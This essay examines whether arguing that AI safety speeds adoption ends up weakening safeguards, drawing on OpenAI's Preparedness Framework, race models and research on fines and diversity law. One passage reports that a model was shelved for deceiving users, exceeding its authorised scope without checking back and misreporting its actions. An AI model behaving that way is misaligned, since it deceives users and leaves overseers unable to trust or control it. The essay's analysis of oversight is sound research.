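# Safety as a competitive advantage: when the argument that safeguards speed adoption weakens them

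## The claim that safety speeds adoption, and how to tell whether it weakened a safeguard

The business case for safety is the claim that safeguards add more revenue, trust or speed than they take away. A safeguard is a rule, test or control meant to reduce harm from a product or activity. In artificial intelligence (AI), examples include a filter on a chatbot's answers and a law that requires testing. AI companies, lawmakers and the staff who oversee AI inside ordinary firms all make the claim, usually to people who suspect that safety slows things down. A safety team that can point to new customers will probably get its budget more easily than one that can point only to accidents that did not happen. But if a company keeps a safeguard because it helps adoption, meaning the spread of a product's use among customers, firms or government bodies, the company loses that reason once the safeguard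 starts to hurt adoption.

### A release test and the power to refuse

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities before it releases them. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes the procedure. The document is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which safeguards its models need at each level of capability. The version of 15 April 2025 tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each.

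OpenAI staff put a model through automated evaluations and write up the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report, on the planned safeguards, and judges whether they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

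None of these steps stops a model by itself. The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The test therefore matters to the extent that the chief executive and the board use their power to block a model.

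A safeguard is a constraint if it can stop or delay something its owner wants to do. The same test can be a constraint in one firm and a formality in another. Wilson (2024) pointed out in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that companies across the industry had promised to test their models, but nothing prevented them from releasing a model they had found to be unsafe. The distinction also applies to the methods listed in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which include sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Blocking safeguards stop an action directly, but monitoring is a constraint only if someone who sees an alarm can halt the work.

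On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that, because of test results, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the two evaluations on which it did worse than the previous model: staying within its authorised scope and reporting the actions it had taken. These results concern the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in the framework concern a model's capabilities.

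This was a constraint in practice, because a planned product did not ship. But it was a fairly easy case, since a model that deceives its user and oversteps its instructions is a bad product for the buyer, and OpenAI could have shelved it on commercial grounds alone. A more revealing case would be a model that customers love but that also helps a stranger build a weapon. The episode also does not show what would have happened if the safety staff had wanted to stop and the chief executive had not.

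*Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for flexible AI regulation over prescriptive rules. It compares good regulation to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but protects other people only while someone keeps a firm grip on the handle. The comparison also shows a drawback of flexibility, which is that flexible oversight can look much like no oversight until something goes wrong.

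### Four versions of the business case

People who say that safety is a competitive advantage mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Some people who say that safety speeds adoption mean that buyers prefer safe products. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has built its public identity on this idea. Its co-founder and policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic* that the company's essential bet is that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". But when Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Perrigo judged that the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei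 put the delay at roughly six months and said that it had "real commercial consequences".

That does not refute Clark, because a reputation for caution may have earned the money back since. But when Amodei made the decision, safety and revenue conflicted, and he did not choose based on revenue. He told Perrigo that Anthropic mostly runs like a normal business, but that its legal structure leaves it free to do the right thing when something affects "people outside the market transaction". He was describing external harm, which falls on people other than the seller and the buyer. A company will pay for a chatbot that keeps its data private, but it has much less reason to pay extra so that somebody on another continent cannot use the same chatbot to culture a virus. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, warned in the same article that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's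 "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

Another version of the claim treats public trust as a condition of adoption. Wilson used it to argue for mandatory safety tests before release. By her figures, 5% of US businesses used AI at the time, and 39% of Americans would trust it at work. She reasoned that testing would raise trust and that trust would raise use, as it has for aircraft and food. A commentary in Fortune (2026) starts from nearly the same premise, calling trust "a competitive advantage", but favors outcome-based rules and continuous evaluation of what systems do in practice, with the emphasis on what happens after release. The link between trust and adoption doesn't settle which approach is better, but only a test before release can keep a dangerous model from being released.

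The most memorable version of the claim is that safeguards let an organisation move faster, as brakes let a car. Arati Prabhakar, then President Biden's science adviser, applied it to AI regulation in July 2023, saying in Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023) that good rules let you go faster "once you know that you're in control". By 2026 the comparison was common in business schools. Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026) presents a white paper by the management professor Hubert Pun, who draws the comparison from Formula 1. A contributor to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity* also draws it from Formula 1, and adds that AI governance is not a set of "bureaucratic roadblocks". Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School, quoted in *AI Governance* (Srinivasan, 2026),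 used the same image to warn that firms are adopting AI faster than anyone can work out which brakes they need.

The comparison with brakes is much older than AI. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that cars travel faster than they otherwise would "because they are provided with brakes". Later editions added material near the end but left the rest of the wording unchanged, according to Elliott (1994), in *Joseph A. Schumpeter and the Theory of Democracy*. There may well be earlier uses. Schumpeter was defending big firms against the charge that they held back output, not arguing for public safeguards. His brakes were patents, secret processes, long contracts and high prices, which he thought gave a firm enough security to make risky long-term investments.

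Schumpeter's firms braked for their own benefit and decided for themselves when to do it, as a driver does. The analogy therefore fits safeguards that protect the organisation using the AI, and the failures that Ivey Business School lists are mostly of this sort: invented citations in official reports, chatbots making false promises, and coding agents wiping whole databases. It fits badly when the people at risk are outside the organisation, like pedestrians outside the car. It also doesn't cover a decision never to release a model. The argument justifies brakes because they let the car go faster over the whole journey, but a test that keeps a model off the market for good doesn't speed anything up, except perhaps by sparing the company a disaster.

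The last claim is that one firm's good practice pulls its rivals up, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". OpenAI's 2025 framework offers some support. In the footnotes, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A shared format is modest evidence, because two firms can fill in the same kind of report and respond to a bad result in entirely different ways. The framework also allows for the opposite effect, since OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

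### What counts as weakening

A constraint is weakened when a change in its text or in practice makes it less likely to stop or delay anything. Five such changes can be at least partly observed. OpenAI's documents illustrate each one, though not always with an actual case of weakening.

- *A higher trigger.* The trigger is the level of danger at which a safeguard begins to apply. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, the company announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. Had OpenAI moved the threshold up beforehand, the same model would have escaped that requirement.
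- *A duty turned into a goal.* OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains both kinds of wording. Structured safety documentation "should be required" before certain training runs continue, while full safety cases, meaning comprehensive arguments about risk backed by evidence, are an "aspirational north star". Nobody can breach a north star.
- *A new exception.* The clause about competitors is one. OpenAI listed it among the changes in its 2025 revision and attached conditions: the company must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit publicly to the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.
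- *A less independent checker.* OpenAI undertakes to bring in outside evaluators for deeper capability tests only "when available and feasible". It could go from outside testers to its own staff without altering a word of the policy.
- *Less enforcement.* The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records. If the newspaper is right, the rules stayed as they were while the team charged with applying them went.

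"Weakening" here describes a change without judging it, since a weaker constraint can be an improvement if the old one stopped harmless things. Some edits that look like cuts change nothing. In 2025 OpenAI also deleted the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its framework, saying they had played no operational part. If that is accurate, the deletion didn't loosen the requirements for any model. Removing persuasion from the tracked risks did weaken the framework, because a model's power to persuade no longer triggers anything under it, though OpenAI still handles political manipulation through its usage policies.

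### Did the argument cause the change?

Suppose a company spends years telling customers that safety is good for business and then cuts a safeguard. That argument may have made the cut easier, but it may equally have had no effect, with the cut caused by competition, politics, cost or new knowledge.

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework shows that changes in one document can have several causes. OpenAI justified the exception on competitive grounds, saying that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk if another developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards. It moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to a list for further research, arguing that much of the relevant information is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It turned to automated evaluations partly because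 it now released models more often. The commitments on outside testing come under the heading "Building trust", a few pages from the loosened clauses, so a reader looking for the language of trust might easily blame it for the loosening.

Political arguments can weaken safeguards without any reference to customers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals in AI, with the United States and China each citing the other. Abiri traces the belief to both governments and companies. Its claim that safeguards slow the nation down is close to the opposite of the business case, which is that they speed adoption. Abiri uses the business case against it, saying that companies find well-designed governance makes development smoother. Because people who want stronger safeguards also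 make the business case, its appearance near a change to a safeguard is little evidence that it weakened the safeguard.

The simplest rival explanation for a weakened safeguard is its cost. Wilson estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini model. A company would save almost nothing by dropping such tests and would hardly need a new justification to keep them. By contrast, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The two percentages measure different things, but a safeguard as expensive as the monitoring is a target for cuts however its defenders justify it.

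Four tests help to separate the argument from these other causes. The easiest to apply is whether people made the claim before the safeguard changed. If they made it only afterwards, it was an excuse, and something else caused the change. Almost any change to an AI safeguard after 2023 passes this test, because officials and companies have been saying that safety speeds adoption since at least that year.

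A better test is whether the people who made the change gave adoption as their reason. OpenAI's exception fails this test because the company cited competitors. But stated reasons can be misleading. A firm that cuts a test to save money has a strong incentive to say that newer science has made the test unnecessary, and a firm that cares mainly about sales may prefer to talk about trust. Internal emails and sworn testimony are better evidence than a change log, but outsiders usually see them only after something has gone badly wrong.

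If the business case is weakening safeguards, a company should first cut those that do not help sales. Protections for outsiders should go before protections for customers, and powers to refuse before certificates that a sales team can show. The 2025 framework does not fit this pattern well. OpenAI kept its biological and chemical thresholds, including the undertaking to halt development, though few customers would miss them. But this is only one document from one company, so it is weak evidence. Even where the pattern appeared, it could only distinguish commercial motives from politics or new knowledge. It could not show that the argument that safety speeds adoption had caused the cuts, because a firm that simply wanted profit and had never made that argument would cut in the same order.

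Testing whether the business argument weakened a safeguard requires a comparison with similar safeguards defended on other grounds, such as legal duty or national security, to see whether those lasted longer. Imagine two equally expensive release checks in the same firm, one defended as a selling point and the other as an obligation to the public. If the firm drops both in the same round of cuts, the selling-point argument was not what ended the first. If it drops only the first, that argument becomes a plausible cause. This is the strongest of the four tests and the hardest to run, because people don't choose justifications at random. They tend to make the business case where the law is weak and management is reluctant, so a safeguard defended that way was probably fragile already.

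## Theory and models: why commercial reward supports some safeguards and not others

Economists have a standard account of when safety is profitable for a company. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied it to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is, and its customers know too, either before they buy or from what happens afterwards. Customers who prefer safer products will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years must also consider its reputation and possible lawsuits. Under these conditions, it will spend money on safety out of self-interest.

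The business case for safety therefore holds only if buyers value safety, can observe it, bear the harm themselves, and reward safety more than speed. If one of these conditions fails, the safeguards that depend on it lose their commercial support.

### Four premises about buyers

A buyer who doesn't care about a risk won't pay to reduce it, and some safeguards make the product worse for the person paying. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes them safer but slower. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to write malware annoys some legitimate security researchers. The company pays to build such a safeguard and also loses sales because of it. In theory, the market rewards a safeguard only if the extra amount buyers will pay for it exceeds these costs. How much buyers actually care has to be measured with surveys and sales data.

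Buyers who care about safety still need to be able to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, gives the classic model of what happens when they can't. Each owner knows the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average. In Akerlof's example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* want to sell. Those cars have an average quality of *p*/2, so a buyer values them at three-quarters of *p* on average. Nobody will therefore pay *p*, whatever *p* is, and the market collapses even though every car could have been sold at a price that benefited both sides.

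Unlike the owner of an old car, who is stuck with its quality, an AI company chooses how much testing to do. A similar problem still arises if buyers can't tell whether a model has been tested. Suppose an untested model costs 4 to supply and is worth 6 to a buyer, a tested one costs 8 and is worth 12, and sellers charge the most that buyers will pay. If buyers can tell the two apart, a company earns 4 by testing and 2 by not testing, so it tests. If they can't, and believe that half the models on sale have been tested, they will pay 9 for any of them. A company then earns 1 by testing and 5 by not testing, so companies stop testing. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to 6 and every company earns 2. Companies therefore have a commercial interest in ways to prove that they are safe, since they would each earn 4 if buyers could recognize tested models.

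Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies for markets where buyers can't judge quality. An audit or a certificate could do this for AI, but only if it measures what matters for safety. If customers can see only the certificate, the company has a reason to buy whichever one is cheapest. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't evaluate aviation software and will find machine-learning models at least as hard to evaluate. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. The company may not know how safe its model is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. If it is overconfident, it will underspend on safety even when its customers would pay for more.

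Even when buyers have perfect information, the market does not correct for external harm, which falls on people who didn't choose the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, and Askell and colleagues use the case to show that one defect can injure pedestrians as well as the occupants who chose the car. With some AI products, nearly all the harm is external. For example, when a court system buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer if it is biased. Microsoft argued publicly that others could misuse facial recognition to violate people's privacy or suppress political speech, and it asked governments to require safeguards. It would have had less need to ask if it could have recovered the cost of those safeguards from its customers.

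The last premise concerns speed. A customer may value safety, be able to judge it and stand to be harmed without it, yet still buy from whoever ships first. Early companies can lock in users who would find switching expensive, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues conceded that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They presented their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If that advantage is small, a company loses little when a safeguard delays a launch by a few months.

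### Two safeguards and one profit test

A small example shows what happens when a company keeps only profitable safeguards. Safeguard A might be a privacy feature that customers like, and safeguard B a check that stops strangers from using the model to attack a third party. The units are arbitrary, and the sales figure is the extra income a safeguard brings in before subtracting its cost.

| | Cost to the company | Extra sales | External harm prevented | Gain to the company | Gain to society |
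|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 2 | 5 | 3 | +3 | +6 |
| Safeguard B | 4 | 1 | 20 | −3 | +17 |

The company keeps A and drops B, although B is worth nearly three times as much to society. The last column counts the extra sales as a benefit, which is right if they reflect something new that customers value. If the company took those sales from rivals, A is worth 1 to society and B is worth 16.

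The company loses 3 on B, which prevents 20 of harm, so a law that made it pay for just over 15% of that harm would be enough to make B worth keeping. Reputation could also be enough. Together the two safeguards cost 6 and bring in 6. If customers saw safety as a single package and would withdraw all their extra business on learning that B had been dropped, the company would break even by keeping both, and would profit if A were slightly more popular. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that a company's general reputation for caution protects outsiders as well as customers. But it depends on customers noticing when B is dropped. If they don't, the company can drop B, still collect the full 6, and make a profit of 4 instead of breaking even.

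A company that sought only profit would drop an unprofitable safeguard whether or not anyone argued that safeguards speed adoption. The argument can therefore weaken such a safeguard only if the company kept it for another reason, such as a legal duty or a founder's conviction, and the argument weakened that reason.

### When a safer product does more harm in total

The example treats the harm a safeguard prevents as fixed. But if safety speeds adoption, people will use the product more, and each extra use carries some risk.

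Suppose people use a product *N* times, with an expected harm of *h* each time, so that total harm is *N* × *h*. A safeguard then cuts the harm per use by a fraction *r*, while use grows by a fraction *g*. The new total is *N*(1 + *g*) × *h*(1 − *r*). It is higher than the old total when (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, which rearranges to:

*g* > *r* / (1 − *r*)

If a safeguard removes 30% of the harm per use, total harm rises above its original level once use grows by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. The safeguard cuts that to 70 per million, but if use then grows to 1.5 million conversations a day, 105 will be harmful. Growth of about 11% is enough to cancel a 10% cut in harm per use, but use would have to reach ten times its original level to cancel a 90% cut.

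This calculation assumes that the safeguard caused all of the growth, which is usually wrong. Suppose use would have doubled anyway because the chatbot got cheaper, and the safeguard attracted a further 20%. There would then be 200 harmful conversations a day without the safeguard (2 million at 100 per million) and 168 with it (2.4 million at 70 per million), so it reduces the harm by 32 a day. Someone who compared the 168 with the original 100 might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had backfired. The right comparison is between use with the safeguard and use without it over the same period. The safeguard raises total harm only if the first divided by the second exceeds 1/(1 − *r*). Here the ratio is 1.2 and the limit is 1.43. If the safeguard caused none of the growth, the ratio is 1 and total harm is always lower than it would have been.

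The more a safeguard speeds adoption, the higher that ratio goes, which is a problem for people who make the business case. A safeguard that doubles a product's use must remove more than half of the harm per use to reduce total harm. Supporters of the business case may well have a good answer, because the product's benefits grow with use too, and the new users may have left a more dangerous rival. The formula also assumes that new uses are as risky as old ones, but they may be more or less risky. It fits badly where harm doesn't build up use by use. If one person can cause a catastrophe in a single session, the number of ordinary sessions is nearly irrelevant.

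### Races between developers

Models of technology races mostly leave out customers and look at how developers affect one another. In the basic mechanism that Askell and colleagues describe, one company spends less on safety and moves faster, which pushes its rivals down the ranking and gives them a reason to cut safety spending too. They all finish in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised minimum safety standards to a level that most people accept.

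*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the mechanism formally. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

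Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams settle at the safety level where the expected gain equals the expected loss, which is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

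With *µ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it does so 80% of the time. With two teams and half as much enmity, the risk falls to zero. If two teams with maximum enmity each learn their own capability, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams does not always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

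In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions can only slow a team down, whereas the business case for safeguards is that they also speed adoption. The model leaves out customers, but they can be added by letting their preference for safety win back a fraction *b* of the speed lost to precautions. A team's score then becomes capability minus (1 − *b*) times safety, which is equivalent to the original race with *µ* replaced by *µ*/(1 − *b*). In a race between two bitter rivals, customers need to make up half of the lost speed to bring about complete safety. With five rivals, they need to make up 80%. Commercial reward can therefore in principle stop a race to the bottom without making up all the lost speed, though it has to make up more as the number of rivals grows. But customers can reward only the precautions they see and care about, and developers would still cut the rest.

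In a later model, better safety technology can itself make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, models two states competing for a decisive strategic advantage. In each round, a state can deploy the technology or wait, which gives it a chance to learn more. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both sides. It can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster.

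In one of the paper's examples, enmity between two states is fairly low and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both states deploy their most powerful versions if they draw level. Below 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions from the start. If engineers cut the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, given the paper's other numbers.

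Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Safeguards can act like better brakes, which lead a driver to go faster, and the driver may go so much faster that the journey becomes more dangerous. Once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, they can't respond to a safety improvement by deploying something more dangerous, so any further improvement lowers the risk. Improvements are therefore more likely to help when enmity is high. If AI companies already release the strongest models they can build as soon as they can, this theory gives little reason to worry that making those models safer will increase the risk.

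Both models apply imperfectly to companies. Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse for each side than losing, which is reasonable for two states facing nuclear war. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues point out that this limit may lead it to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. To a firm close to bankruptcy, a catastrophe and a lost race might look about equally bad, which is the case of maximum enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the incentive to cut corners is strongest. However, the people who run companies have friends and children, so they have reasons beyond the share price to avoid a disaster.

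### From legal duty to business case

Askell and colleagues often assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but use it as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". Sociologists of law have studied a similar process in American employment, where managers took over a duty that Congress had imposed for reasons of justice and began to defend it as good business.

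The duty came from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita (2001), in *Diversity rhetoric and the managerialization of law*, analysed writing about diversity in professional management publications from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, using both counts and close reading. They coined the phrase "managerialization of law" for the process they found, in which "legal ideas are refigured by managerial ways of thinking" as those ideas move from the legal world into companies.

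*The Concept of 'Diversity' among Swedish Consultants* (Leiva, 2011) divides the process into three changes. Managers widened the idea to include personality, communication style and dress as well as race and sex. They replaced its rationale, condemning discrimination because it wasted talent and hurt productivity. And they presented diversity as new and more advanced than the law, or left the law out altogether. *The Social Psychology of Inclusion* (Williams, 2022) reports that Edelman and colleagues counted how often articles on workplace diversity gave each rationale, and found that nearly 50% mentioned its value for profit, 30% mentioned fairness and 19% mentioned law.

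The history of diversity management suggests that a business case can spread well even when it rests on a false number. *Discourses of Diversity, Equality and Inclusion* (Oswick and Noon, 2014) describes the keyword searches behind the 2001 study, which found few articles on diversity before 1987, then a steep rise to a peak in 1993. The rise began with a report called *Workforce 2000*, which forecast that US-born white men would make up only 15% of new workers by 2000. The forecast rested on a conceptual mistake, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later showed that it was wrong, but by then management writers had turned it into a crisis that called for a new style of management.

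The evidence so far concerns what people wrote. Experiments on how managers respond to different justifications bear more directly on whether employers then protected minorities less, and data from law firms are suggestive. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Definition of Diversity Expands, Hiring of Racial Minorities Stalls* describes a study of about 3,000 law offices between 2010 and 2019. Some 83% added categories with no legal protection, such as perspective or communication style, to their diversity statements. Each added category was associated with a lower share of racial minorities on staff, but not a lower share of women. This is consistent with the wider definition having diluted the duty, but also with firms that had failed to hire minorities widening their definition afterwards to look better, a possibility the researchers raise.

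*Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* (Plitmann 2022) compares other explanations for the poor record of diversity programmes. Edelman and her co-authors think that many programmes were window dressing against lawsuits. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev think that employers were sincere but did not know what worked. Plitmann blames the law's own concept of diversity, which the Supreme Court had already defined broadly in a 1978 case on university admissions, so managers who diluted the idea were in that respect following the judges. Plitmann also reports that federal reviews of government contractors had improved the figures, and that the gains declined once the Reagan administration reduced enforcement. Reagan took office in 1981, six years before the articles on diversity took off. At least part of the weakening therefore looks political, and the business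 case may have taken the place of enforcement that had already been reduced.

In a comment on Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), Kimberly Krawiec identifies three conditions that make merely symbolic compliance likely: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. AI safety seems to meet all three. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk, and outsiders cannot look up how much reduction is sufficient. But the parallel is weaker in another way. Employers had a binding statute to reinterpret, whereas many AI safeguards began as voluntary promises with a commercial purpose, and the business case could not have eroded a duty where none existed.

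Hawkins (2017) comes close to the best reply on behalf of the business case. In *The Long Arc of Diversity Bends Towards Equality*, she defends workplace diversity programmes against critics on her own side of politics. She accepts that employers now run them mainly for business reasons and that some go badly wrong. But she argues that they have become more important to women and minorities because courts and agencies have enforced discrimination law less vigorously in recent years. Leiva's interviews with 14 Swedish diversity consultants similarly suggest that the consultants may see their work as extending the law's ideals to people the statute leaves out, even where a researcher sees dilution. The interviews are better evidence of the consultants' motives than of their results. Hawkins does not want commerce to replace the law. She asks courts to interpret Title VII in ways that encourage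 programmes that promote equality and restrain those that do harm.

Her reply works well for safeguard A, which might not exist if nobody had noticed that customers liked it. It is weaker for B. If no law requires B and nobody in management cares about it, the business case makes no difference. If a law does require B, a manager who has learned to think of safety as a way to win customers will eventually ask why the company is spending 4 to earn 1.

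## Experiments on business framing, fines and who pays the auditor

Whether managers would drop a safeguard for that reason depends partly on psychology, some of which experiments can test. Researchers have introduced fines for behaviour that only conscience had restrained, compared business and moral arguments for the same policy, and changed who pays factory auditors. These experiments deal with day-care centres, hiring and pollution, so applying them to AI safeguards assumes that people inside an AI company would react similarly.

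### When a penalty becomes a price

Economists speak of crowding out when money displaces a moral motive. In a 1997 study by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, described in *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014), Swiss citizens seemed less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when they were offered compensation. Penalties can have a similar effect. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied dilemmas in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person gains by leaving the effort to others. In their first two studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than with none. The second study suggested that this happened because the penalty led people to treat an ethical decision as a business one.

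Suppose that cheating saves a firm 10, and that inspectors catch one cheat in ten and fine them 20. A manager who asks whether cheating is wrong can ignore these numbers, but one who asks whether it is profitable will compare the 10 saved with an expected fine of 2, and cheat. Edelman and colleagues called this shift the managerialization of law, though here it happens in one person's thinking. The result holds only when penalties are weak, since a fine of 200 would raise the expected fine to 20 and make cheating unprofitable.

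*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known field experiment, which tracked late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents hadn't come. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each centre.

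| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine, and it did not come back down when the fine ended. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The fine was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter in Israel charged.

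Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late. Some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child, and they learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. Lateness climbed over several weeks, which fits this account well, because parents could have been testing whether anything worse would follow.

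If the fine removed parents' guilt, attaching money to a duty can weaken people's sense of that duty. If it only gave parents information about the penalty, their sense of duty may not have changed. A company that learns how small a regulator's largest fine is might cut its precautions for the same reason, whatever its managers believe about right and wrong.

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine later got the opposite result from Gneezy and Rustichini, who had not claimed that every fine would backfire. In January 2013 it began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin found that late pick-ups fell by almost 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the burden on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude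 the child.

Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the moral explanation and the design of the fine together. Before-and-after figures from one town can't separate the effects of these three or rule out another cause. Lateness was also rarer in Asnières before the fine, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5% at the six centres in Haifa. Still, the French case shows that a financial penalty and a moral reason can coexist, at least when the penalty is serious and the authority keeps repeating the reason.

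Online survey experiments have also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. Respondents said they would be less likely to be late to a hypothetical day-care centre if it charged a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. This counts against a general rule that fines backfire, although the respondents were not keeping a real teacher waiting.

A laboratory experiment offers one reason for the mixed results. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some a low fine, and some a fine proportional to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made people who generally cared about others less likely to do the task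 and more selfish people more likely. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that it no longer looked like payment for a favour, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task.

If the same split exists inside companies, the business case for a safeguard could persuade a finance director who had never cared about it, but it could also give an engineer who already cared a reason to treat it as optional. The net effect would depend on which of them decides.

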